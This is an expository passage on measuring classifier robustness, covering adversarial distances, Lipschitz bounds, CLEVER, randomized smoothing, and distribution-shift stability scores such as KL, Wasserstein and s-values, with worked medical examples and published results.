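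Random noise rarely points directly towards the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that for linear classifiers with d input values, random changes have to be larger than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √d, because typically only about 1/√d of a random change's length points towards the boundary. For an image with 1,024 pixels, √d is 32. An adversarial distance of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that random noise of size 0.5 is likely to change the answer.

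### Lower bounds from slopes

A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. A lower bound on the distance to a changed answer requires an argument that covers every possible change to the input. One such argument uses how steeply the classifier's score changes as the input changes.

Let the margin be the winning category's score minus a rival's, and suppose that the margin can't change by more than L per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, after Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down the condition in 1864.) A change r then lowers the margin by at most L‖r‖. The rival can't win until the margin reaches zero, so any change that lets it win must satisfy L‖r‖ ≥ margin, and therefore

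‖r‖ ≥ margin / L

When there are several rival classes, the lower bound is the smallest of these ratios. A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes both the margin and the slopes ten times larger and leaves the ratios unchanged.

For the linear classifier, the margin is 12 and the slope is 5 everywhere, so the lower bound of 12/5 = 2.4 is the exact distance. For the circular boundary, the slope is twice the distance from the centre, so it grows without limit and no single L works for every input, but a bound on the slope near the patient is enough. Within 5 units of (6, 8), the slope is at most 30, which gives a lower bound of 75/30 = 2.5. Within 1 unit, the slope is at most 22 and 75/22 is 3.4, but this calculation covers only changes of size up to 1, so the lower bound is only 1. A neighbourhood of about 2.9 units gives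 the best lower bound, which is also about 2.9. Together with DeepFool's result, this puts the true distance between 2.9 and 5.1.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large network. Multiplying the constants of the network's layers is an easy way to get a valid L, but the product is typically much too large, which makes the resulting lower bound much too small.

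*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work on networks designed to avoid this problem. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too, and a single run gives a certified radius, a distance within which the answer is guaranteed not to change. Under L2 this radius is the margin divided by √2, because a change can lower the top class's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. A margin of 0.5 guarantees a radius of 0.35. Training must also increase the margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero.

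This approach is hard to apply to transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the slope has no upper limit, much as with the circle. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design widely used for images.

### CLEVER estimates the slope by sampling

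Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score for networks too large for an exact analysis. It uses the same ratio of margin to slope, but estimates the steepest slope near the input instead of proving a limit on it. The steps for one input and one rival category are:

1. Choose a neighbourhood around the input. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5.
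2. Pick 1,024 random points in it, compute the slope of the margin at each and keep only the largest.
3. Do this 500 times, to get 500 largest slopes.
4. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these 500 numbers and take its upper end as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate. If the result is more than the neighbourhood's radius, use the radius instead.

Repeating this for every rival and taking the smallest result gives the score for the input.

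The fourth step is needed because the steepest sampled point is probably not the steepest in the neighbourhood. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of the largest values from big random batches settles into a stable form, that form must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, as do the slopes in the neighbourhood. For nearly all the images they checked, a statistical test found no significant misfit.

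A good fit to the sampled slopes doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. A network's slope can be shallow almost everywhere near an image but very steep in a small region that contains none of the half a million sampled points. The estimate of L is then too low and the CLEVER score too high. For some images in the paper's tests, the supposed lower bound exceeded the size of a successful attack.

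### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size or design, but only by turning the network into a different classifier. To classify an input, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this answer is safe under L2. If p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer A, and there are two categories, then

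certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

To see why, suppose p_A = 0.9 and someone shifts the input. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The other answer, B, covers 10% of the old cloud, and in the worst case it covers as much of the new cloud as possible. This happens when B's 10% lies where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, at the far end in the direction of the shift. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28σ from the original input. A shift of size d moves the centre of the cloud d closer to this boundary, so A's share becomes Φ(1.28 − d/σ). This stays above one half, and A remains the majority answer, as long as d is less than 1.28σ.

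With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. The classifier still labels at least 78% of the noisy copies A after a shift of 0.25, and at least 61% after a shift of 0.5.

For a linear classifier, smoothing gives the exact distance. In the example with the score of 12, noise with σ = 1 gives the score a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a noisy copy stays positive is Φ(12/5) = 0.992, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.992), or 2.4.

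With more than two categories, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. If A gets 90% and the runner-up 5%, the radius is 1.46σ. Many researchers still use the two-category formula, treating all the rivals as one, so that they have only one probability to estimate. This gives a smaller radius, and none if A gets less than half the copies. As Delattre and colleagues point out, the longer formula can still certify such an input. If A gets 45% and the runner-up 20%, the radius is 0.36σ.

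Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee comes with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If 90,000 of those copies are assigned that class, the lower limit is about 0.897, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that p_A = 0.9 would give. If all 100,000 are, the radius is still only 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same class and whose true distance is therefore infinite.

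They tested the method on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the noise level that worked best for each radius.

| L2 radius | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise (σ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a hospital that ran the original network without the noise would have no guarantee.

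### From single distances to a score for the model

The simplest way to score a whole model is to average the adversarial distance over many inputs, as Fawzi and colleagues did in 2015. Their average doesn't use the true labels, so a wrong answer far from the boundary raises it as much as a right answer at the same distance. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem with certificates. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it will stay wrong throughout the input's neighbourhood.

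Conversely, a classifier can have perfect accuracy and a tiny average distance to a changed answer. Fawzi and colleagues imagine small square images that each contain a vertical or horizontal line. Every pixel is slightly brighter in images with vertical lines and slightly darker in the others. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without detecting the line's direction. If the images are 5 by 5 pixels and the brightness shift is 0.01 either way, the L2 distance to a changed answer is only 0.05, even though the pixels in the line differ from the background by 1.

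Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the size of the input before averaging, which gives the 0.19% for GoogLeNet. This makes it easier to compare images of different sizes, but the score still depends on the units. For the patient at (3, 2), the relative L2 distance is 2.4/3.61, or 67%. Switching to grams per litre reduces it to 3.96/20.2, or 20%, even though the absolute distance increases.

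Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size. Mouton and colleagues' results for medical images under attack were estimates of robust accuracy at an L-infinity size of 4/255. Testing with attacks tends to overestimate it, because the attack may miss a change that causes an error, while certificates tend to underestimate it. Wrong answers lower robust accuracy, but a case that fails just below the chosen size lowers it as much as one that was wrong from the start. Siedel and colleagues describe two models that both score 0%, one whose distances all fall just short of the limit and one with no robustness at all.

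The choice of size can also decide which model wins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five CIFAR-10 networks that shared a design but differed in their training. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies:

| Training method | Size 1/255 | Size 4/255 | Size 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
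| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins under several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four robust methods at a perturbation size of 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three sizes tested are within the range that researchers normally use for this dataset. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent conferences, 12 reported results for only one size.

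Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the whole robustness curve, which shows the error at every perturbation size. Subtracting the error from one gives robust accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy at size zero and falls as the size grows. The curve can also reveal that a model has learned to pass one particular test. The curves for two of their networks bent at about the size used in training, which may mean that training moved the decision boundary just past that point and little farther.

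The mean distance is the area under the robust-accuracy curve, provided that errors count as zero. Give each of n cases a distance D, which is its adversarial distance if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. A case counts towards robust accuracy at every size below D and at none above it. On the graph, it therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and length D, with area D/n. Adding up the strips gives the mean. In symbols, with A(ε) for robust accuracy at size ε,

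∫ A(ε) dε = (1/n) × Σ ∫ 1[ε < Dᵢ] dε = (1/n) × Σ Dᵢ

where the integrals run from zero to infinity and 1[ε < Dᵢ] is 1 when ε is less than Dᵢ and 0 otherwise.

For example, if three patients have distances of 2.4, 0.6 and 0, where 0 means the model already gets that patient wrong, robust accuracy is 2/3 for changes up to size 0.6 and 1/3 from there to 2.4. The area under the robust accuracy curve is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which is also the mean of the three distances.

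The same argument applies to certified radii. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) defines the average certified radius (ACR) as the mean radius over the test set, counting misclassified cases as zero. ACR is therefore the area under the certified-accuracy curve. Researchers still use such areas to choose between settings. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), for example, picks the noise level that gives the largest area.

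Like AUC, the mean distance can hide large differences. Suppose two models both have a mean distance of 1.0. Model A has a distance of 1.0 for every case. Model B has a distance of 2.0 for half of its cases and 0 for the other half, which it gets wrong.

| Size of change | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |
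| Mean distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If there are two equally common categories, model B is no better than tossing a coin. It still ties with a model that is always right on unchanged data, because large distances on some cases make up for errors on others. The distances also have no upper limit, so a few very robust cases can raise the mean a lot. This is one reason to be wary of ACR, which *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) rejects as a way to compare models. A clinic that knows how large the changes in its data are likely to be would do better to look at robust accuracy for changes of about that size.

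### When a small change should change the answer

A model does better on all these scores if it keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. This assumes that the right answer also stays the same, which a norm can't show because it measures only the size of the change.

Take a 32-by-32 greyscale scan, with brightness from 0 to 1, in which a lesion shows up as a patch of four pixels that are 0.5 brighter than their surroundings. Compare erasing the lesion with brightening the whole scan by 0.05:

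| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erase the lesion | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brighten every pixel | 51.2 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

Under L1 and L2, erasing the lesion is the smaller change. A model that is robust to every L2 change up to 1.6 would have to keep reporting the lesion after it was gone. L-infinity correctly treats erasing the lesion as the larger change in this example, but only because the lesion is bright. If the lesion were just 0.05 brighter than its surroundings, the two changes would be the same size under L-infinity.

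Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show the same problem with a photograph of rose hips. They made four separate changes to it, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. The photograph still showed rose hips after they added noise, applied motion blur or changed the colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. Because all four changes are the same size, no L-infinity limit can allow the first three and exclude the fourth. They conclude that perfect robust accuracy under such a norm may be neither achievable nor desirable.

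Training a model to ignore overly large changes can make it less accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained a handwritten-digit classifier on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose from 1% to 4.4%. When they used DeepFool's smaller changes instead, the error rate fell to 0.8%. They attribute the increase to the fast gradient sign method making changes so large that the altered images no longer resemble real data. They also show that enlarging DeepFool's changes can turn a 1 into something like a 7.

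One alternative is to measure how similar two images look to people, as DreamSim does with a neural network trained on human similarity judgments. But attackers can fool such networks too, and similarity judgments are harder to collect for data that even experts find difficult to compare.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an input towards known examples of other categories. For each example, it takes the part of the change that points towards the example and divides it by half the distance to it. The score is the largest result, or zero if the change leads away from all of them. Suppose the input is at (0, 0) and the only example from another category is at (4, 0). A change of (2, 0) scores 1 because it goes halfway to the example. Changes of (0, 2) and (−2, 0) are the same size as (2, 0) under L1, L2 and L-infinity, but both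 score 0.

The test of projected displacement used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. This damage was assumed to leave the correct label unchanged, and was compared with edits that turn one photograph into another from a different category. Any L-infinity limit that excluded the label-changing edits also excluded several kinds of harmless damage. Limits based on projected displacement or DreamSim could separate most of the damage from the label-changing edits, and projected displacement did not need a pre-trained vision model. Projected displacement gave high scores to severe fog, snow and frost, which can hide most of what is in a picture.

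A label change is easy to detect when one whole photograph replaces another, but it would be much harder to detect when it depends on a small lesion. Suppose the nearest healthy scan comes from another patient and lies at an L2 distance of 10, mostly because of differences in anatomy. Erasing the lesion changes the diagnosis, but this change of size 1.0 would have a projected displacement of only about 0.02. The method lets users mark the most important regions of an image, which could correct this, but someone would first have to mark the lesions.

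## Distances between populations as robustness scores

The adversarial distance describes a change to one input, so it doesn't capture a change in the mix of patients. Other robustness scores measure how far a whole population, or the model's own set of probabilities, has to move before something goes wrong. Calculating them requires a distance between two distributions.

### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

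The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the share of patients in each category. If P is the original population and Q the new one, then

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) × ln[Q(i)/P(i)]

where the sum runs over the categories. If the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 20%, the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044. This number is related to chance. In a random sample of n patients from the old population, the probability that 20% or more are ill is at most e^(−nD), which is 1.2% for 100 patients.

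KL divergence is 0.044 going from 10% to 20% but 0.037 going back, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It is also infinite whenever the new population contains a category the original lacked.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which patients' values have to move to turn one population into the other. For a single measurement, sorting both lists of values and matching them in order gives this minimum. If one clinic's patients are 40, 50 and 60 years old and another's are 45, 55 and 80, the moves are 5, 5 and 20 years, and the distance is 10 years. If the second clinic's patients were 41, 51 and 61, the distance would be only 1 year. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because no exact age appears on both lists. However, the Wasserstein distance depends on the units and the norm, as adversarial distance does, while changing the units does not affect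 the KL divergence.

### The smallest harmful shift

The basic score has the same form as adversarial distance, with a population in place of an input:

stability = min D(Q‖P) such that the model misses its target on Q

Suppose two models are each right for 90% of a hospital's patients, of whom 80% are under 65 and 20% are older.

| | Accuracy under 65 | Accuracy at 65 and over | Overall accuracy |
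| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven model | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Even model | 91% | 86% | 90% |

The target accuracy is 85%, and only the age mix can change. If q is the share of older patients, the uneven model's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25q, which reaches 85% when q is 40%. The smallest harmful shift doubles the share of older patients from 20%, and its size is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.105. The even model's accuracy is at least 86% for any age mix, so its stability is infinite.

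With more than two groups, many mixes would bring accuracy down to the target. The nearest one in KL divergence comes from multiplying each group's share by e^(λ × error rate) and rescaling the shares to add up to 1. λ is just large enough to reach the target, and is 3.9 for the uneven model. Finding the smallest harmful shift therefore requires searching over only one number, λ, however many groups there are.

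A model's stability depends heavily on which shifts are allowed. If individual patients, rather than whole age groups, can become more or less common, the smallest harmful shift raises the share of patients the model gets wrong from 10% to 15%. The size of this shift is 0.012 for both models and for any other model with 90% accuracy, so without some restriction on the shift, stability gives the same information as accuracy on a different scale.

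With the Wasserstein distance, the patients' data can move while their diagnoses stay fixed. In the earlier example, three patients have adversarial distances of 2.4, 0.6 and 0, where 0 means that the model is already wrong. The smallest shift that cuts accuracy from 2/3 to 1/3 moves one patient by 0.6, an average of 0.2 per patient. Cutting accuracy to zero takes an average shift of 1.0, which is the mean adversarial distance. That mean is therefore also a stability score, but with a failure threshold nobody would set, since the model fails only when it gets every patient wrong.

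The usual alternative is to fix the size of the shift and find the worst performance within it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), for example, analyses models trained for the worst loss within a given Wasserstein distance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, prefer to fix the performance target, because people find it easier to judge a tolerable error rate than a plausible KL divergence. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) agrees. This seems right, but someone who learns that a model's stability is 0.105 still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

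### The s-value and later stability measures

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply this recipe to statistical findings, such as that a treatment helps patients on average. The finding fails if the average effect falls to zero. With D for the KL divergence of the nearest population where that happens,

s = e^(−D)

so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding, and 0 means that no shift of the permitted kind would. If the effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then s = e^(−μ²/2σ²). A treatment that lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average has an s-value of 0.88 if the standard deviation between patients is 4 points, and 0.14 if it is 1 point. Studying more patients would shrink the p-value but leave the true s-value where it is.

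They demonstrate the s-value on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets whose best-fitting lines have the same slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002). The s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The points in the dataset with an s-value of 0.63 follow a curve, so the slope of the fitted line depends on which part of the curve most of them come from.

The zeros can overstate robustness because KL-based scores account only for new mixes of the cases already in the data. In the last dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. No reweighting of these points can bring the slope to zero, but a single recording error could, such as writing down 7 instead of 12.5 for the eleventh point's vertical value.

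Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly to rank findings. Based on their experience, they suggest that those who want a cut-off treat anything above 0.6 as a warning. That is quite strict, since a shift at that cut-off would raise a group's share of the population from 20% to about 67%. The uneven model's s-value is 0.90 if failure means accuracy falling to 85%. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional s-values, in which only one chosen variable's distribution can shift and everything else keeps its relation to that variable. The age example is a shift of this kind.

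Namkoong and colleagues applied the idea to prediction models. They trained three models on 2015 data from a US health survey to predict whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They computed how far the distribution of ten core variables, such as employment and health status, would have to shift before the error rate reached 44%, about three times its starting level.

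| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability (KL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but was the least stable. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its accuracy and AUC fell substantially, while those of the other two models stayed steady. It had relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over time.

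The score correctly identified the model to worry about, but the differences between the models' scores were misleading in size. The random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet in later years it performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. They also prove that stability against large falls in performance is inherently hard to estimate, because it depends on rare, badly predicted cases.

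In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) report performance on the worst-predicted fraction of patients instead of using KL divergence. They built a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards and tested it on 60,998 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%, meaning those with the highest expected loss given 91 patient characteristics. When the subset was reduced to about the worst 10%, the AUC fell below 0.944, the AUC of a simpler baseline model. The KL divergence between the worst 10% and the full population is ln 10, or 2.3, which is 0.1 on the s-value scale. Unlike a divergence alone, the subset can be examined, and here it led to recognisable groups, such as the 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81.

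*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers data errors as well as changes in the mix of patients. It uses one penalty for changing a patient's data and another for making a patient more or less common. The ratio of the two penalties can determine which model scores best. Adversarially trained networks scored best when the penalty for changing data was low, and networks trained to concentrate on badly predicted cases scored best when the penalty for reweighting patients was low.

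The shift can also be limited to a single variable. Among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, two models that predicted death were both highly sensitive to age. One of them, a logistic regression, had high accuracy for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but low F1 scores when averaged over deaths and survivals. It seemed to be predicting survival for the young and death for the old, making little use of their symptoms. Fitting a separate model for each age group raised those F1 scores substantially. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) has since extended the approach beyond classifiers by finding the smallest shift that would split or merge clusters.

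### Shifting the model's own probabilities

The same approach can also score individual predictions. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) perturb the model's probability distribution, rather than the patient's data, until the predicted class changes. They consider a prediction more trustworthy if it would stay the same despite large errors in the model. They found that these scores still worked with small training sets and under distribution shift, where standard measures of uncertainty did worse.

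Their method needs a generative model, which estimates how common every combination of disease and patient features is. Most classifiers are discriminative and estimate only the probability of each class for a patient with given features. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, Lassance and De Bock (2026) proposed a score that works for these too. Two distributions are within a factor r of each other if the odds between any two events differ by at most a factor of r. The robustness of a prediction is the largest r for which every distribution within that factor of the model's still predicts the same class. The paper rescales this to 1 − 1/r so that it lies between 0 and 1.

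Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of bronchitis and 10% of asthma. Pneumonia leads bronchitis by a factor of 2 and asthma by a factor of 6. A change in the odds of less than a factor of 2 can't put either rival ahead. A factor of exactly 2 is enough for bronchitis to draw level, and such a distribution always exists, because one can make all bronchitis cases more common and all pneumonia cases rarer. Asthma would need a bigger change, so its probability doesn't matter. With p₁ and p₂ for the two highest probabilities, the score is

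1 − p₂/p₁

or 0.5 for this patient. If the top class had only 30% and each of seven rivals had 10%, the score would be 0.67, even though the model would be less sure of its answer.

With only two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so the score ranks patients in the same order as the top probability. It therefore gives a doctor no new information about which of a model's predictions to trust. The score is also too high when the model is overconfident. If a model gives its top class a 99% probability for every patient, each prediction scores 0.99, however often the model is wrong. Lassance and De Bock therefore recommend calibrating the model first.

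If the true distribution is within the factor r of the model's, the model gives the same answer as the true probabilities would. But nobody knows how far the true distribution is from the model's, and the factor has to bound the change in odds between every pair of events. Raising the share of older patients from 20% to 40% changes the odds between age groups by a factor of 2.67. This exceeds the pneumonia patient's factor of 2, even though a change in the age mix alone need not alter that patient's probabilities.

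The main experiments used the score to choose between classifiers, on 15 public datasets with 15 random splits each. For each split, Lassance and De Bock found the two most accurate of three tree-based models on validation data. They used the more accurate one by default and switched to the runner-up when its robustness was higher by more than a certain ratio. One version of the rule, RS-D, sets this ratio to maximise overall validation accuracy. The other, RS-I, sets it where the runner-up's advantage is greatest among the cases it would take over. The table shows how many times each method beat the single model with the best validation accuracy.

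| Selection method | Original labels | 5% of training and validation labels corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RS-D | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| RS-I | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| META-DES (an existing method) | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| KNORA-U (an existing method) | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The improvements were small. With the original labels, neither rule gained more than half a percentage point of accuracy on any dataset, and RS-D lost 1.4 points on one. The advantage over existing methods was clearer with corrupted labels, but random labelling errors poorly represent how patients differ at a new hospital. None of the rival methods switched based on the top probability alone, so it is unclear whether dividing by p₁ helps.

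The choice of odds as the measure is also somewhat arbitrary, as Lassance and De Bock say. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tried other distances on generative models and found that the scores still tracked accuracy.

### Distance from the training data

Stability is how far the population could move before the model fails. It is easily confused with distance from the training data, which is how far a patient or population has already moved. Calculating that distance requires no knowledge of the model's errors.

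For a single patient, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. With μ for the average of the training data and Σ for its covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary together, it is

√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose two lab values each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Patients at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean under L2, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The values usually rise and fall together, so a patient with one high and one low value is much more unusual than a patient with two high values.

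The energy distance between two populations is twice the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other, minus, for each population, the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. If one clinic's patients are aged 40 and 60 and another's are 50 and 70, the energy distance is 2 × 15 − 10 − 10 = 10. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a measure of how well networks separate classes internally. It was one of three measures that gave inconsistent results, in some cases showing more separation in untrained networks than in trained ones.

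*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes hospital monitoring systems that raise an alarm when incoming data are far from a reference set. But a large distance may be harmless. If the share of older patients in the worked example fell from 20% to 2%, the KL divergence would be 0.15, compared with 0.105 for the smallest harmful shift, yet the uneven model's accuracy would rise to 94.5%.

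Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built an extreme case using two chest X-ray networks. They altered the networks' internal representations only in directions that have no effect on the final layer, so the outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while the representation signals did no better than guessing the average. A representation signal best predicted losses in AUC, however. Both networks had missed the study's minimum AUC of 0.75 on these images, so the results are about monitoring methods rather than clinical safety.

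A small distance can be just as misleading. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain symptom, and a model diagnoses a disease in exactly those patients. At first 90% of patients with the symptom have the disease and 10% of the others do, so the model is right 90% of the time. Then a new virus starts causing the same symptom, and only 50% of patients with the symptom now have the original disease. Accuracy drops to 70%, but if half the patients still have the symptom, every distance calculated from the inputs alone is zero.

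The KL divergence would be 0.26 if it included the diagnoses, but the clinic can calculate that only after confirming who was ill. Directional stability scores don't cover this change either, because they apply only when the relation between inputs and disease stays fixed. In the age example, the uneven model would also fall to 85% if its accuracy for older patients dropped from 70% to 45% and the age mix stayed the same.

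## Controlled tests of the robustness scores themselves

A robustness score meant as a lower bound on adversarial distance is wrong if an attack succeeds with a smaller change to the input. Siedel and colleagues ran this check on CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound by dividing the classifier's margin by the steepest slope found at random points near the input.

Siedel and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks of similar design. The "standard" network had ordinary training. The "robust" one was also trained with random noise and other random alterations. The "adversarial" one had been trained by another group against deliberate attacks. For each of 500 images, Siedel and colleagues ran two attacks and kept the smaller distance, recording it as 0 if the network already misclassified the image.

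The mean L2 distances were 0.146 for the standard network, 0.305 for the robust one and 1.778 for the adversarial one. The last figure is partly a guess, because the attacks failed on 4% of the images, which were assigned the largest distance found for any other image. Under L-infinity, the robust network's mean distance (0.0102) was also about twice the standard network's (0.0052). Robust accuracy at 8/255, a common test size, would have shown almost no difference between these two networks, with 0% for the standard one and 1.4% for the robust one. That test size (0.031) is about three times the robust network's mean distance, so both networks misclassify nearly every image.

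These distances also depend on the software. Siedel and colleagues found that many attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular package, overstate the distance. Its version of DeepFool often made larger changes than necessary. Its versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps in the most damaging direction, always made changes as large as the size limit allowed. The team's own small-step version of PGD gave much smaller distances.

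CLEVER did badly. The table shows its L2 results for the standard and robust networks. "Too high" means that the score is greater than the distance of a successful attack.

| Random points sampled | Standard: mean score | Standard: too high | Robust: mean score | Robust: too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.117 | 37.3% | 0.303 | 36.4% |
| 200 | 0.100 | 26.3% | 0.217 | 25.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.099 | 20.3% | 0.174 | 18.5% |
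| 512,000 | 0.090 | 15.3% | 0.161 | 17.5% |

For the adversarial network, 13.9% of the scores were too high at the most demanding setting. All these percentages are minimums, since a better attack might expose more errors.

The fastest setting gives the highest robustness scores, because its small sample is more likely to miss the steepest points. The slowest setting, which the original CLEVER paper used, took 19 hours for the standard network and 32 for the robust one.

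For the robust network under L-infinity, 54% of the scores were too high even at the setting that used the most computation. The mean CLEVER score was 0.0128, above the mean attack distance of 0.0102. Valid lower bounds can't have a higher mean than the attack distances for the same images, because each bound is at or below the true distance for its image, which is at or below the attack distance.

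A mean score below the mean attack distance doesn't show that the individual scores are correct. Under L2, the standard network's mean score was 0.090 and its mean attack distance was 0.146, yet at least 15% of the individual scores were too high. Under L1, the scores tended to be too low. The standard network's mean score was 0.18, compared with a mean attack distance of 3.66, and many images scored 0, which is valid as a lower bound but useless.

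Siedel and colleagues suspect that CLEVER gave a misleading score for the robust network because of how the network was trained. Training with random noise probably makes a network's slopes gentle at random points, which are the only points CLEVER samples, while an attack searches for the steep ones. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018) had warned of a similar failure in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, published the same year as CLEVER. Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's slopes useless for finding attacks without removing the input changes that fool it. The slopes might be zero or very noisy, or they might point the wrong way. Most attacks follow the slopes, so they fail, and the network looks more robust than it is. A developer can cause this deliberately or by accident.

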